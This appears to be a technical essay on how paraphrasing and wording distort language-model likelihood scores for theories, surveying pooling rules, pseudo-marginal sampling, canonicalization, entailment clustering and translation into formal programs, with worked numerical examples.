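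A *dilution prior* spreads one share of probability over each group of similar models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes one application, a prior that is uniform over theories instead of individual models. One of George's versions measures the distance between every pair of models and weights each model in proportion to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equally distant models each get a third. If the third model then moves to coincide with the second, the first gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, as they should.

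This version could in principle work for sentences, with distance measured between the predictions they imply. However, it is exact only when there are two distinct theories. If there are three equally distant theories, one with ten wordings and the others with one each, the ten wordings together should get 33%. They get 48%, which is still much closer than the 83% they would get from equal weights.

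Double counting can also go unnoticed in a model's predictions. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports that, on the same data, a uniform prior and two dilution priors gave about equally good predictions but very different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model. Someone who only wants forecasts might not mind this difference, but it matters for working out which theory is true.

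Forecasters can also use *stacking*, which chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) warns that Bayesian averaging does poorly when the list contains many similar weak models, and notes that duplicates have no effect on stacking, because splitting a model's weight between two identical copies leaves the combined prediction the same. But stacking weights measure each model's contribution to a forecast, not the probability that the model is true, so stacking can't replace a posterior over theories.

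Samplers have the same problem when one object has several representations. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) studies GFlowNets that build graphs, such as molecules, one node at a time. Different steps can lead to the same graph, and a sampler that treats the results as different produces too many graphs with few symmetries. Kim and colleagues correct this by rescaling each finished graph's reward according to its number of symmetries, which a program can compute. This correction can't be applied directly to theories stated in English, because nobody can count the possible wordings and, unlike copies of a graph, they don't automatically have equal rewards.

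### Long wordings and complex theories

Many priors penalize complex theories, and length is an easy stand-in for complexity. But a sentence can be long because the theory makes many claims or because the writer used many words. Compare three sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Cost at 1 nat per word, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The coin lands on heads 75% of the time. | 9 | 0 |
| In the long run, the proportion of this coin's flips that come up heads is 75%. | 16 | 7 |
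| The coin lands on heads 75% of the time on weekdays and 60% on weekends. | 15 | 6 |

The second sentence states the same theory as the first. The third adds a distinction between days and another percentage, yet this prior makes it e times as probable as the second. A penalty on the third sentence makes sense because, unlike the second, it picks one of many ways to divide the week and one of many percentages, and the prior probability has to be shared among all the alternatives.

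*Language and Experience* avoids this by applying its prior to the program rather than the English description. Under this prior, any two kinds of object interact with probability 0.25, and every kind of interaction is equally likely. With nine kinds of interaction, adding an interaction rule lowers the log prior by ln(0.75 / (0.25/9)), or about 3.3 nats, however many words it takes to describe the rule.

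A formal language doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts that John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap tried to derive prior probabilities from the logical form of hypotheses alone, and that most logicians consider the project a failure. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates one reason. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" has the same form as "All emeralds are green" and is as short, so neither form nor length can explain why the first is less plausible.

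### Both effects in one sampler

The two effects combine in a GFlowNet whose reward is the likelihood times the string probability, like the one Hu and colleagues trained. In this invented example, there are no flips yet, all short wordings have the same string probability, and the padded wording has a few extra words that lower its log probability by 3 nats.

| Wordings of the biased-coin theory | Wording of the fair-coin theory | Share of samples for the fair coin |
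|---|---|---|
| 1 short | 1 short | 50% |
| 10 short | 1 short | 9% |
| 1 short | 1 padded | 5% |
| 10 short | 1 padded | 0.5% |

In the last row, the fair-coin theory is 5.3 nats behind for reasons unrelated to the coin. If the coin is fair, each flip favors that theory by 0.14 nats on average, so closing the gap would take about 37 flips with correct likelihoods.

When a sampler covers all possible strings, padding a statement of a theory makes each text less probable but increases the number of texts. If a sentence has ten equally likely continuations, each resulting text is a tenth as probable as the sentence they share, so together the ten are as probable as that sentence. Padding therefore doesn't lower the total probability of all texts that begin by stating the theory.

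Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, start from the same kind of posterior to search for prompts. Each candidate z is an instruction that should account for a small set D of example inputs and outputs, much as a theory accounts for data. Their target is

p(z | D, M) ∝ p(D | z) p_ref(z | M)

where p_ref is the string probability under a reference model, and M is a *meta-prompt* that asks for an instruction. Cho and colleagues include the string probability to discourage overfitting and keep the instructions linguistically plausible. Neither purpose requires that it measure how likely an instruction is to be the right one.

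The reward they trained on replaces the likelihood with the number of training examples that the target model answers correctly, plus a small constant. They made this change after sampling 1,000 prompts for each of six classification tasks. On all six, the training likelihood correlated less well with accuracy on new examples than the number of correct training answers did. This suggests that the likelihood depended on features of the prompts other than how well they conveyed the task.

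The change also makes the string probability much more influential. With 32 examples, raising the probability of every correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 would add 19 nats to the log-likelihood. Going from 16 correct answers to all 32 only doubles the new reward, a gain of 0.69 nats, and one extra token of probability 0.5 in the string cancels that gain.

Even so, many of the best prompts are long, and some are cut off mid-sentence by the 150-token limit. For a task about choosing the larger of two animals, the prompt's first sentence gives the whole rule, and the rest repeats that an imaginary friend has applied it correctly. The meta-prompt encourages this by presenting the examples as the work of a friend who followed an instruction. Each such prompt has a tiny string probability, but there are very many of them, which may be why the sampler still produces them.

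Extra text can also change what a score measures. The best prompt for a subtraction task wrongly tells the model to subtract the second number from the first and then subtract another 8, yet it reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The prompt also works through an example with the correct answer, and the target model may have followed that instead. A high score for such a prompt is therefore weak evidence for the rule it states.

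The string probability of an instruction also changes during the search, because the program changes the meta-prompt at every step. The meta-prompt contains five of the training examples and up to three earlier prompts, at least one of them a top performer, and each step replaces those earlier prompts. This suits Cho and colleagues, who want to find one prompt that works well. On ten text-generation tasks, updating the meta-prompt raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 80.2%. In a posterior over theories, using this meta-prompt would count some of the data twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. It would also tend to raise the prior of any theory whose wordings had already done well, since a model is more likely to write a sentence that resembles those in its prompt.

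## Does averaging over paraphrases remove the problem?

Averaging scores over paraphrases removes the wording effects that differ from one paraphrase to the next, but not the effects that all the paraphrases share. The average also depends on who or what writes the paraphrases.

To average over paraphrases, a person or a language model writes several paraphrases of each theory, and someone checks that each one still states that theory. The model then scores every wording with the same template and data, and a pooling rule combines the scores into one number per theory.

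Paraphrases need checking because they can easily add a detail that the original question lacked. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had a model reword a question about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically. The right answer is saliva in the mouth, and two of the wrong options begin with "Enzymes". One rewording asked which organ or region starts the process "through enzyme secretion", which may steer a model toward those two options.

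Every theory also needs to be scored on the same number of wordings. ParaEval, the scoring method in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, adds about five paraphrases to each answer option and counts only the highest-scoring wording. A small English model got 33.3% of MMLU questions right with the original wordings. Paraphrasing only the correct options raised this to 62.5%, but paraphrasing all the options gave 34.0%. Someone who tries several wordings of a favorite theory but only one of each rival gives the favorite the same kind of advantage.

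### Four ways to pool scores

The *paraphrase distribution* q gives the probability that the generator produces each wording. Let w₁ … w_k be k wordings drawn from it, and let Lᵢ be the likelihood score of the data with wording wᵢ in the prompt. The four main pooling rules estimate different quantities:

| Rule | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of string probabilities | Σ p(wᵢ), counting each distinct wording once | The probability that the model writes the theory in any form |
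| Mean of likelihoods | (1/k) Σ Lᵢ | The probability of the data after a wording drawn at random from q |
| Mean of log-odds or log-likelihoods | (1/k) Σ log Lᵢ | The average score on the log scale |
| Best of k | max Lᵢ | The score of the most favorable wording |

The first rule, for priors, gives too low a result until the list contains every wording. Drawing wordings at random from a generator can correct for the missing ones if we know the probability q(w) that it produces each wording w. We then average p(w)/q(w) over the draws, where p(w) is the wording's string probability. In the earlier coin table, the two wordings of the biased-coin theory had string probabilities of 40 and 10 in a billion. If a generator picks each half the time, a draw gives 40/0.5 = 80 or 10/0.5 = 20, which average to the correct total of 50. This works only if the generator can produce every wording of the theory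 and nothing else.

The other rules can rank two theories differently. Suppose theory A's two wordings have likelihood scores of 0.16 and 0.04, and both of theory B's have 0.09. A ranks higher by the mean of likelihoods (0.10 to 0.09) and by best of k (0.16 to 0.09). B ranks higher by the mean of log-likelihoods, because its geometric mean is 0.09 and A's is 0.08.

The more a theory's scores vary across wordings, the more its combined score depends on the rule used to combine them. If the log scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the log of the mean likelihood exceeds the mean log-likelihood by s²/2. This difference is negligible when s is 0.3 nats but reaches 2 nats when s is 2. Averaging likelihoods therefore favors theories with unstable scores, compared with averaging log scores. Taking the best of k wordings also favors them, and the advantage grows with k. For normally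 distributed log scores, the best score exceeds the mean by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations with five wordings and 2.5 with a hundred.

### Averaging before or after combining the data

The order of the steps matters when there is more than one data point. Suppose two wordings of a theory give these likelihoods:

| | First data point | Second data point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
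| Wording 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Multiplying first and then averaging gives 0.16, while averaging first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference is 0.45 nats, nearly as much as the evidence in the four coin flips.

The mean of the products treats one unknown wording as the right one for all the data. This makes sense when a sentence is ambiguous and one of its readings holds throughout the experiment. The product of the means treats each data point as if it came with its own randomly chosen wording. Neither assumption describes true paraphrases very well, because the choice of words has no effect on the coin.

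With a lot of data, taking the mean of the products is almost the same as taking the best of the k wordings. Suppose one of ten wordings scores 0.05 nats higher per data point than the others. After 1,000 points it leads by 50 nats, so the other nine contribute almost nothing to the mean. The log of the mean is then about ln 10 (2.3 nats) below the best wording's log score.

Averaging at each data point lets opposite errors cancel. In the earlier example of shared words, the "heads" wording gave heads a probability of 0.786 and the "tails" wording gave it 0.711. The mean is 0.748, close to the correct 0.75. Over 1,000 flips with 750 heads, averaging per flip lowers the theory's score by about 0.01 nats compared with a perfect score. Averaging the two likelihoods of the whole sequence lowers it by about 3.7 nats, because each wording is slightly wrong on every flip.

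For yes-or-no outcomes, the mean of log-odds does even better in this example, giving exactly 0.75. Averaging log-probabilities is riskier if the resulting probabilities aren't rescaled to sum to 1. In the table above, the geometric mean is 0.4 for both an outcome and its opposite, which adds up to only 0.8. A theory whose wordings disagree this much would lose 0.22 nats on every data point.

### Errors that more paraphrases cannot remove

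If each paraphrase adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to a log score, and all of them share an error b, the typical error of the mean log score is

√(b² + σ²/k)

For Claude Haiku 5.5, Potash's split gave about 0.64 nats of noise and 0.35 nats of persistent error. If the residuals for further wordings behaved the same way, the typical residual would be 0.73 nats with one wording, 0.40 with ten and 0.36 with a hundred, so most of the possible improvement would come from the first ten.

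The split between σ and b depends on which paraphrases are used. The priming error in the coin example canceled because one wording mentioned heads and the other tails. A generator asked to reword the "heads" sentence might write "Heads comes up three times out of four" or "This coin has a 75% chance of heads", and the priming would favor heads every time. Averaging over a thousand such paraphrases would still give about 0.786.

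The result can depend on which model writes the paraphrases. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* compares paraphrases from Claude, GPT and Gemini on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The smallest English model got 44.5% right with the original wordings. When only the correct options had paraphrases, its accuracy was 50.2% with Claude's, 59.0% with GPT's and 48.0% with Gemini's. When every option had paraphrases, the scores were much closer together, at 41.5% with Claude's, 42.8% with GPT's and 44.1% with Gemini's.

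### Exact sampling from noisy likelihoods

With pseudo-marginal sampling, random variation between paraphrases need not distort the posterior, even if each estimate uses only one paraphrase. *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) traces the method to Beaumont (2003) and to Andrieu and Roberts's *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009).

The method modifies the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples theories by moving from one to another. At each step the sampler proposes a new theory T′. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it moves from T to T′ with probability

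min(1, p(T′) L(T′) / (p(T) L(T)))

and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, it spends time on each theory in proportion to prior times likelihood.

Let L(T) be the mean likelihood of theory T over the whole paraphrase distribution. There are too many wordings to compute L(T) exactly, so the pseudo-marginal sampler estimates it from a few random paraphrases and keeps the current theory's estimate until it moves to another theory. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) explains that, despite the noise, the sampler converges to the exact posterior if the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning right on average.

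*Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2012) gives the reason. The sampler really moves among pairs (T, u), where u stands for the random draws behind the estimate. It visits each pair in proportion to

p(T) × L̂(T, u) × m(u)

where L̂ is the estimate and m(u) is the probability of those draws. Summing over all possible draws replaces L̂ with its average, which is L(T).

Take theories A and B from the pooling example, with equal priors and one random paraphrase per estimate. The generator picks each of A's wordings half the time, so the pairs have these weights:

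- A with its first wording: 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08
- A with its second wording: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02
- B with either wording: 0.09

The sampler spends 0.10/0.19, or 53%, of its time on A, the same share as if it had used A's mean likelihood of 0.10 from the start.

The mean of the sampled likelihoods is an unbiased estimate of the expected likelihood, but best of k and the exponential of the mean log-likelihood are not. The order of averaging also matters, so to sample with the product of the means, the program must draw paraphrases separately for each data point. In the example with two data points, separate draws give 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 or 0.16, which average to the required 0.25. Using the same draw for both points always gives 0.16.

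Noise slows the sampler down. After a lucky draw gives a theory a very high estimate, the sampler rejects nearly every proposal and can stay at that theory for a long time. Using more paraphrases per estimate reduces this problem but requires more computation.

"Exact" refers only to the posterior for the averaged likelihood. If the generator picked A's first wording 90% of the time, A's mean likelihood would be 0.148 and its posterior 62%. If it picked the second wording 90% of the time, the mean likelihood would be 0.052 and the posterior 37%. The sampler would be exact in both cases, but exactness doesn't establish which paraphrase distribution is appropriate or correct an error that all the paraphrases share.

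### Taking the best wording

To test ParaEval, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* used pairs of models that should know the same things. One model in each pair was trained on English documents and the other on their Spanish translations, with matched tokenizers and settings. Claude wrote short, medium and long paraphrases of each answer option. A program removed duplicates and any paraphrase that matched a paraphrase of a different option.

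The smallest models had 1 billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science exams, their accuracies depended on the pooling rule:

| Scoring rule | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 72.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 |
| Best wording | 70.5% | 70.2% | 0.3 |
| Sum of string probabilities | 71.2% | 70.6% | 0.6 |
| Mean log-probability | 67.2% | 62.4% | 4.8 |

Taking the best wording nearly closed the gap, while averaging log-probabilities doubled it. The average weights all paraphrases equally, including long or awkward ones whose string probabilities can be tiny. Those paraphrases add little to a sum of probabilities. If three wordings have log-probabilities of −10, −13 and −15, the log of the summed probabilities is −9.9, close to the best wording's score, but the mean log-probability is −12.7. The argument for the maximum in ParaEval is that a model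 knows a fact if it recognizes the fact in any form. A prior over theories should instead use the sum, which did nearly as well here.

More paraphrases narrowed the gap further. With wordings drawn at random from a pool written by Claude, GPT and Gemini, the ARC-Easy gap fell from 2.3 points with one wording to 0.5 with thirteen. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between English and Spanish questions fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron-3 120B. Those two models did not have matched training, so part of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in ability between the languages. The best score can only rise as wordings are added, so a smaller accuracy gap doesn't mean that the scores have stopped changing.

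The paraphrases raised the scores of correct and wrong options by similar amounts, so most of the increase cancels when the options are compared. For the English model on ARC-Easy, the best wording scored 1.50 nats above the original for correct options and 1.79 nats above it for wrong ones. For Spanish on ARC-Challenge, one set of results showed increases of 1.83 nats for correct options and 1.71 for wrong ones.

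The effect of wording cancels only on average, however. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the English model's wrong answers became right and 149 right answers became wrong, so the outcome changed on roughly one question in ten. On a genetics question, the original wording of a wrong option, "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations", made it easy to reject, with a log-probability of −30.3. Its paraphrase "Genes can skip generations" scored −12.7, higher than the −17.4 of the correct answer's best wording.

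Taking the maximum can also select bad paraphrases. One correct answer for identifying a mineral was "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", with a log-probability of −28.9. The highest-scoring paraphrase, "Streak test", had −10.6. It names the same procedure but also calls it a test, which makes it a more obvious answer to a question about identification. In a small human check of 20 paraphrases per language, the annotators found only one English paraphrase that did not keep the exact meaning, but even a low error rate matters if the errors tend to score highest.

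### Averaging forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested averaging the log-odds of the probabilities that models state. GPT-4o paraphrased each question about a future event, along with its detailed resolution criteria, and another model call rejected paraphrases that didn't match the original. The forecasting model then gave a probability for each version separately.

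They treat differing answers as prices that a trader could exploit. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one version of a question and 0.4 to the other. A trader moves both prices to a common value p and earns, on each, the change in the log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The guaranteed profit is highest when the trader earns the same whether or not the event happens. Solving for p gives

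logit p = ½ (logit 0.7 + logit 0.4)

so p is 0.555, and the guaranteed profit is 0.095. For any number of paraphrases, the trader's best price is the mean in log-odds.

Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01. Near even odds, this means a difference of about 0.4 nats, such as between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. On questions made from news articles, GPT-4o mini was inconsistent on 27% of pairs and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 53%. Both models date from 2024.

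They then averaged GPT-4o mini's forecasts over four rounds. The first round averages the forecasts for a question and its paraphrase. The second averages that result with the same average for the paraphrase and its own paraphrase. After four rounds, the original wording and four successive paraphrases have weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Wordings one to three steps from the original carry 14/16 of the weight, so small changes in meaning could build up.

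| Rounds of averaging | Inconsistent paraphrase pairs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.185 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.176 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.175 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.174 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.175 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Averaging removed nearly all the inconsistency but improved accuracy only slightly, almost entirely in the first round. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable accuracy gain across the kinds of averaging they tried. For example, averaging each forecast with the one implied by the negated question worsened the Brier score to about 0.20.

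Averaging over paraphrases also didn't make the forecasts obey other rules of probability. The failure rate on one test, whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B), rose from 88% to 95%. Agreement between paraphrases is a weak test by itself, since a forecaster that always outputs 50% passes it.

### Counting answers

When a model gives an answer but no probability, the share of paraphrases that lead to the same answer can serve as a confidence estimate. Yang and colleagues tested this on three multiple-choice science tests with Mistral 7B and two Llama-2 models. The model usually wrote its own paraphrases of each question by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rewriting the question more freely, or making it longer. It then answered ten paraphrases of each question, always giving its most probable answer.

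Under one assumption, this vote estimates the same quantity as the mean of log-odds. With two possible answers, the model chooses A whenever its log-odds for A are positive. Let m be the mean log-odds across paraphrases, and let the deviations from m follow a standard logistic distribution. The share of paraphrases that lead to A is then

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

which is the probability whose log-odds are m. The agreement depends on the size of the deviations. If m is 1, the correct figure is 0.73, but with deviations 0.3 times as large, 97% of paraphrases would lead to A. A model that is less sensitive to wording would therefore look overconfident. If an error common to all the paraphrases makes the model choose the same wrong answer every time, the estimated confidence is 100%.

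In the experiments, voting improved confidence estimates but often reduced accuracy. When Mistral answered each ARC-Challenge question once and every answer was treated as certain, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.258. Voting over lengthened versions of each question cut the gap to 0.133, but accuracy fell from 74% to 60%. The Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2 when summed over the answer choices, barely changed, from 0.517 to 0.509. Averaged over all the tests, the Brier score was lowest at about five paraphrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell with more paraphrases because some of them destroyed the question's meaning.

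The model's own token probabilities for the original question are a stronger baseline than treating every answer as certain. They gave a better Brier score than voting across rewordings in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, even though Yang and colleagues compared them with one of the better rewording methods each time. Voting is therefore mainly useful when those probabilities are unavailable.

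### Starting from a different wording

A pooled score can still depend on which wording comes first. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that scores a question 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and the paraphrase's paraphrase 0.7. Averaging each wording with its own paraphrase gives about 0.55 for the first wording and about 0.65 for the second, so the pooled scores differ by about 0.1, as the original scores for those two wordings did.

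Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, state a condition that rules this out. It requires that every paraphrase of a question lead to the same paraphrase distribution as the original. If q(· | x) is the distribution of paraphrases generated from x, then

q(· | x′) = q(· | x)

for every x′ that the generator can produce from x. The expected pooled score is then the same for all these starting points, as a score for a theory should be. The condition is demanding, because a generator given a technical sentence may well write more technical paraphrases than one given a casual sentence. It also guarantees only agreement, since an error common to all the paraphrases would remain.

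Xin and colleagues need the condition for *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The method sets a threshold using questions with known answers. Its guarantee requires new questions to resemble those, so it can fail if people reword the new questions. Averaging over paraphrases restores the guarantee if the condition holds. If the condition holds only approximately, with distributions that differ by ε on average, m paraphrases can change the coverage rate by at most mε, or 12 percentage points for six paraphrases and an ε of 0.02.

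Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on five multiple-choice datasets, with six options per question and six paraphrases. They replaced the model's raw probabilities with the output of a small classifier trained on its internal states. With the threshold fixed on original questions, the prediction sets for reworded questions contained the right answer between 85.5% (on MMLU) and 93.1% of the time. These deviations are moderate, but large enough that 90% coverage is not guaranteed in practice. Xin and colleagues don't claim that their generator meets the condition.

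They also counted how many answers entered or left the set when someone reworded a question:

| Score | One wording | Mean over six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.203 | 0.171 |
| Raw model probabilities | 0.356 | 0.579 |

Averaging over paraphrases made the classifier's sets of answer options 16% more stable but made the sets from raw probabilities less stable. The second result may be partly due to the comparison, because with one wording, the raw-probability sets for one of the five datasets contained nearly all six options and had little room to change. But the sets from averaged raw probabilities also contained the right answer only 86.1% of the time, well below the target. The classifier improved results more than averaging did, and with the classifier held fixed, accuracy stayed at about 80% after averaging.

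Training such a classifier requires thousands of questions with known answers. It is hard to see how to obtain these for open scientific theories, since no one yet knows which are true.

### Cost in model calls

The simplest way to average over paraphrases multiplies the number of scoring calls by the number of wordings. For 100 theories and 50 data points scored separately, one wording per theory takes 5,000 calls and ten wordings take 50,000. Writing the other nine wordings of each theory one at a time and checking entailment in both directions adds up to 2,700 calls.

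Scoring many short wordings together reduces the computation needed. ParaEval roughly triples the number of tokens, counting both questions and options. On eight H100 processors, it raised the average running time from 25 to 36 seconds for the 1-billion-parameter models and from 23 to 55 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter ones. These times exclude writing the paraphrases, which can be the slowest step. The full procedure of Xin and colleagues was 23 to 83 times slower than asking a question once, and generating paraphrases took 67% to 97% of that time. With stored paraphrases and internal states, the remaining steps took at most 0.2 milliseconds per question.

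Storing paraphrases helps when the list of theories is fixed, but a program that searches for new theories has to write and check paraphrases for every candidate, including the many it will reject. Repeated averaging can cost far more. Paleka and colleagues estimate that applying all ten of their consistency checks takes 49 model calls per question in one round and 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, in four. At the prices they assumed for GPT-4o mini, four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

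## Does a standard form or a baseline correction remove it?

*Canonicalization* avoids scoring many wordings. A map c sends every paraphrase of a theory to one standard wording, the canonical form, and the model scores only that. A wording w then gets the score s(c(w)) instead of s(w).

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) define maps to a standard form for geometric data in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. Applied to theories, their definition requires a map c to meet two conditions. If texts w and w′ state the same theory, c(w) and c(w′) must be the same text, and that text must also state the theory. The second condition rules out a map that turns everything into "The coin is fair." If both conditions hold, rewording a theory can't change its score, but the score can still be wrong.

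### A fixed sentence

The simplest standard form is a sentence with a blank, such as "The coin lands on heads __% of the time." Both "The coin lands on tails 25% of the time" and "The odds of heads are three to one" become "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time."

Take the earlier example in which a coin really lands on heads 75% of the time, the true theory says "tails 25%", and a false rival says "heads 62%". If mentioning an outcome adds 0.4 nats to its log-odds, the data favor the false theory. Mixing "heads" and "tails" looks like the cause, so a standard form ought to help:

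| Form | Heads under the true theory | Heads under the false theory | Average evidence for the true theory, nats per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wordings | 0.668 | 0.709 | −0.012 |
| Both say "heads" | 0.817 | 0.709 | −0.010 |
| Both say "tails" | 0.668 | 0.522 | 0.093 |
| No wording error | 0.750 | 0.620 | 0.038 |

The "heads" form barely helps, because it makes the false theory predict heads 71% of the time and the true one 82%, and 71% is closer to the coin's real rate. After 1,000 flips, the false theory leads by about 10 nats under the "heads" form, while the true theory leads by about 93 nats under the "tails" form. Both forms would pass a test of consistency between paraphrases, since each gives all paraphrases the same score.

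A standard form chosen without testing is like a single random wording, so it typically has a larger error than an average over several wordings. An experimenter might do better by testing several forms on problems where the correct likelihoods are known, such as coin flips and dice rolls, and keeping the most accurate one.

Chemistry allows a test with exactly equivalent inputs. The SMILES notation writes a molecule as a string of characters, and the same molecule has many valid strings, depending on the starting atom and the path taken through the molecule. A program can compute a canonical one. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model o3-mini-high got 69% of atom-mapping questions right when the strings started at a random atom but otherwise followed the canonical rules, and 52% when the strings were fully randomized. *MolecularIQ* (2026)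 also found consistently lower accuracy with randomized strings.

A familiar standard form can help a model, but it can also reveal the answer. In questions about the shortest path between two marked atoms, the canonical string always starts at one of them, so the position of the other often shows how long the path is.

A fixed sentence with a blank also works only for theories that can be stated by filling in the blank. If the map to the standard form fills in 75% for "The coin favors heads", it merges that theory with the more specific theory that the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

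### Rewriting by a model

A language model can rewrite any theory in a standard style, but it may not always arrive at the same text. A true canonical form doesn't change when the same rewriting step c is applied again, so c(c(w)) = c(w) for any wording w. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two versions. In one sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, the wording switched between "safeguard" and "protection".

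Wang and colleagues measured the cycle by the similarity between texts two rounds apart, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. Polishing and clarifying a text are closer to standardization than paraphrasing is, and on longer texts the similarity was 0.86 for polishing and 0.83 for clarifying. The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or between models.

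A model told to paraphrase has to change the sentence every time, whereas one told to leave standard sentences alone might settle on one version. The narrow range of outputs is also encouraging for canonicalization. But canonicalization requires all paraphrases of a theory to reach the same wording, not just each one to reach a stable wording.

Even partial standardization may reduce sensitivity. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, built an agent that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions. On coding tasks, it reduced the variability of the answers' quality scores by 40.7%. But the agent also changes what a prompt asks for. In one example, "fix the code" becomes "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". A theory rewritten this way could gain a claim that the original didn't make.

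### Clustering by entailment

Clustering can pick a standard wording from a list without writing a new one. Kuhn and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of uncertainty over meanings. The algorithm takes the texts one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. A text joins a cluster if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new cluster if there is no match. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities within each cluster, whereas canonicalization would score one representative of each.

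Comparing a text with only one member of each cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, as Kuhn and colleagues assume. An imperfect judge's decisions may not be transitive. Suppose it accepts "heads about three quarters of the time" as equivalent to both "heads 75% of the time" and "heads 73% of the time", but treats the two percentages as different. If the vague sentence comes first, all three end up in one cluster. If "75%" comes first and the vague sentence second, "73%" is compared only with "75%" and starts a new cluster. The order of the list then determines how many theories are counted and which wording represents each.

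Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence about the French capital. The models' average similarity score was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns texts into vectors and compares them, made the opposite error. It rated two versions of an answer that differed only in the key fact as 0.91 similar.

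The first kind of error would split one theory into several entries, each of which might get its own share of the prior. The second would merge rival theories such as "heads 75% of the time" and "heads 25% of the time", which differ by one digit.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognize answers that state the same fact. The encoder improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons. But the training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, which is unsuitable for theories. "The coin favors heads" and "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time" can both be true but make different predictions.

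Another approach is to allow for the judge's errors. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats each verdict as random, with one probability of "equivalent" for texts that really are equivalent and another for texts that aren't, and then looks for clusters in the whole network of verdicts. Real judges probably confuse close meanings more often than distant ones. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such errors and a weak enough judge, even unlimited samples may not be enough to estimate the entropy reliably.

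### Translation into a formal language

If a theory is translated into a program that predicts the data, the language model no longer has to compute the likelihood. "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time" and "The coin lands on tails 25% of the time" would both become a program in which each flip has a 0.75 probability of heads. Running it gives the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.105, and no word in the original sentence can prime that result.

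Wording can still affect the translation. Suppose a model translates "Three flips in four come up heads" into this program four times out of five. The fifth time, it writes a program that puts exactly three heads in every group of four flips. The second program gives the flips a probability of 0.25, so the score from a single translation is usually exact but sometimes too high. Averaging the likelihood over many translations gives 0.134. Because both programs are written out, a person can inspect them and reject the wrong one. An error in a language model's own probabilities is much harder to find and reject.

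Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, averages over translations in this way. He gives Llama 3.3 70B a description of a problem and has it write 1,024 programs in Stan, a language for statistical models. He discards the programs that don't compile and weights each of the rest by the probability it gives to the data. How often the language model writes a program serves as that program's prior.

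One problem concerned a coin that landed heads in 14 of 20 flips. Domke described the coin as fresh from the US mint, apparently standard, or visibly bent. Between 83% and 97% of the programs compiled. The posteriors reflected the different descriptions, as they should. The descriptions gave different information and were not paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rewording changes the result.

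The result was more fragile on a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod. Only 1.2% of the programs worked with 30 observations, and only 0.4% with 150. With 150 observations, a single program received almost all the weight, so the posterior could change completely if rewording the description made the model less likely to write that program.

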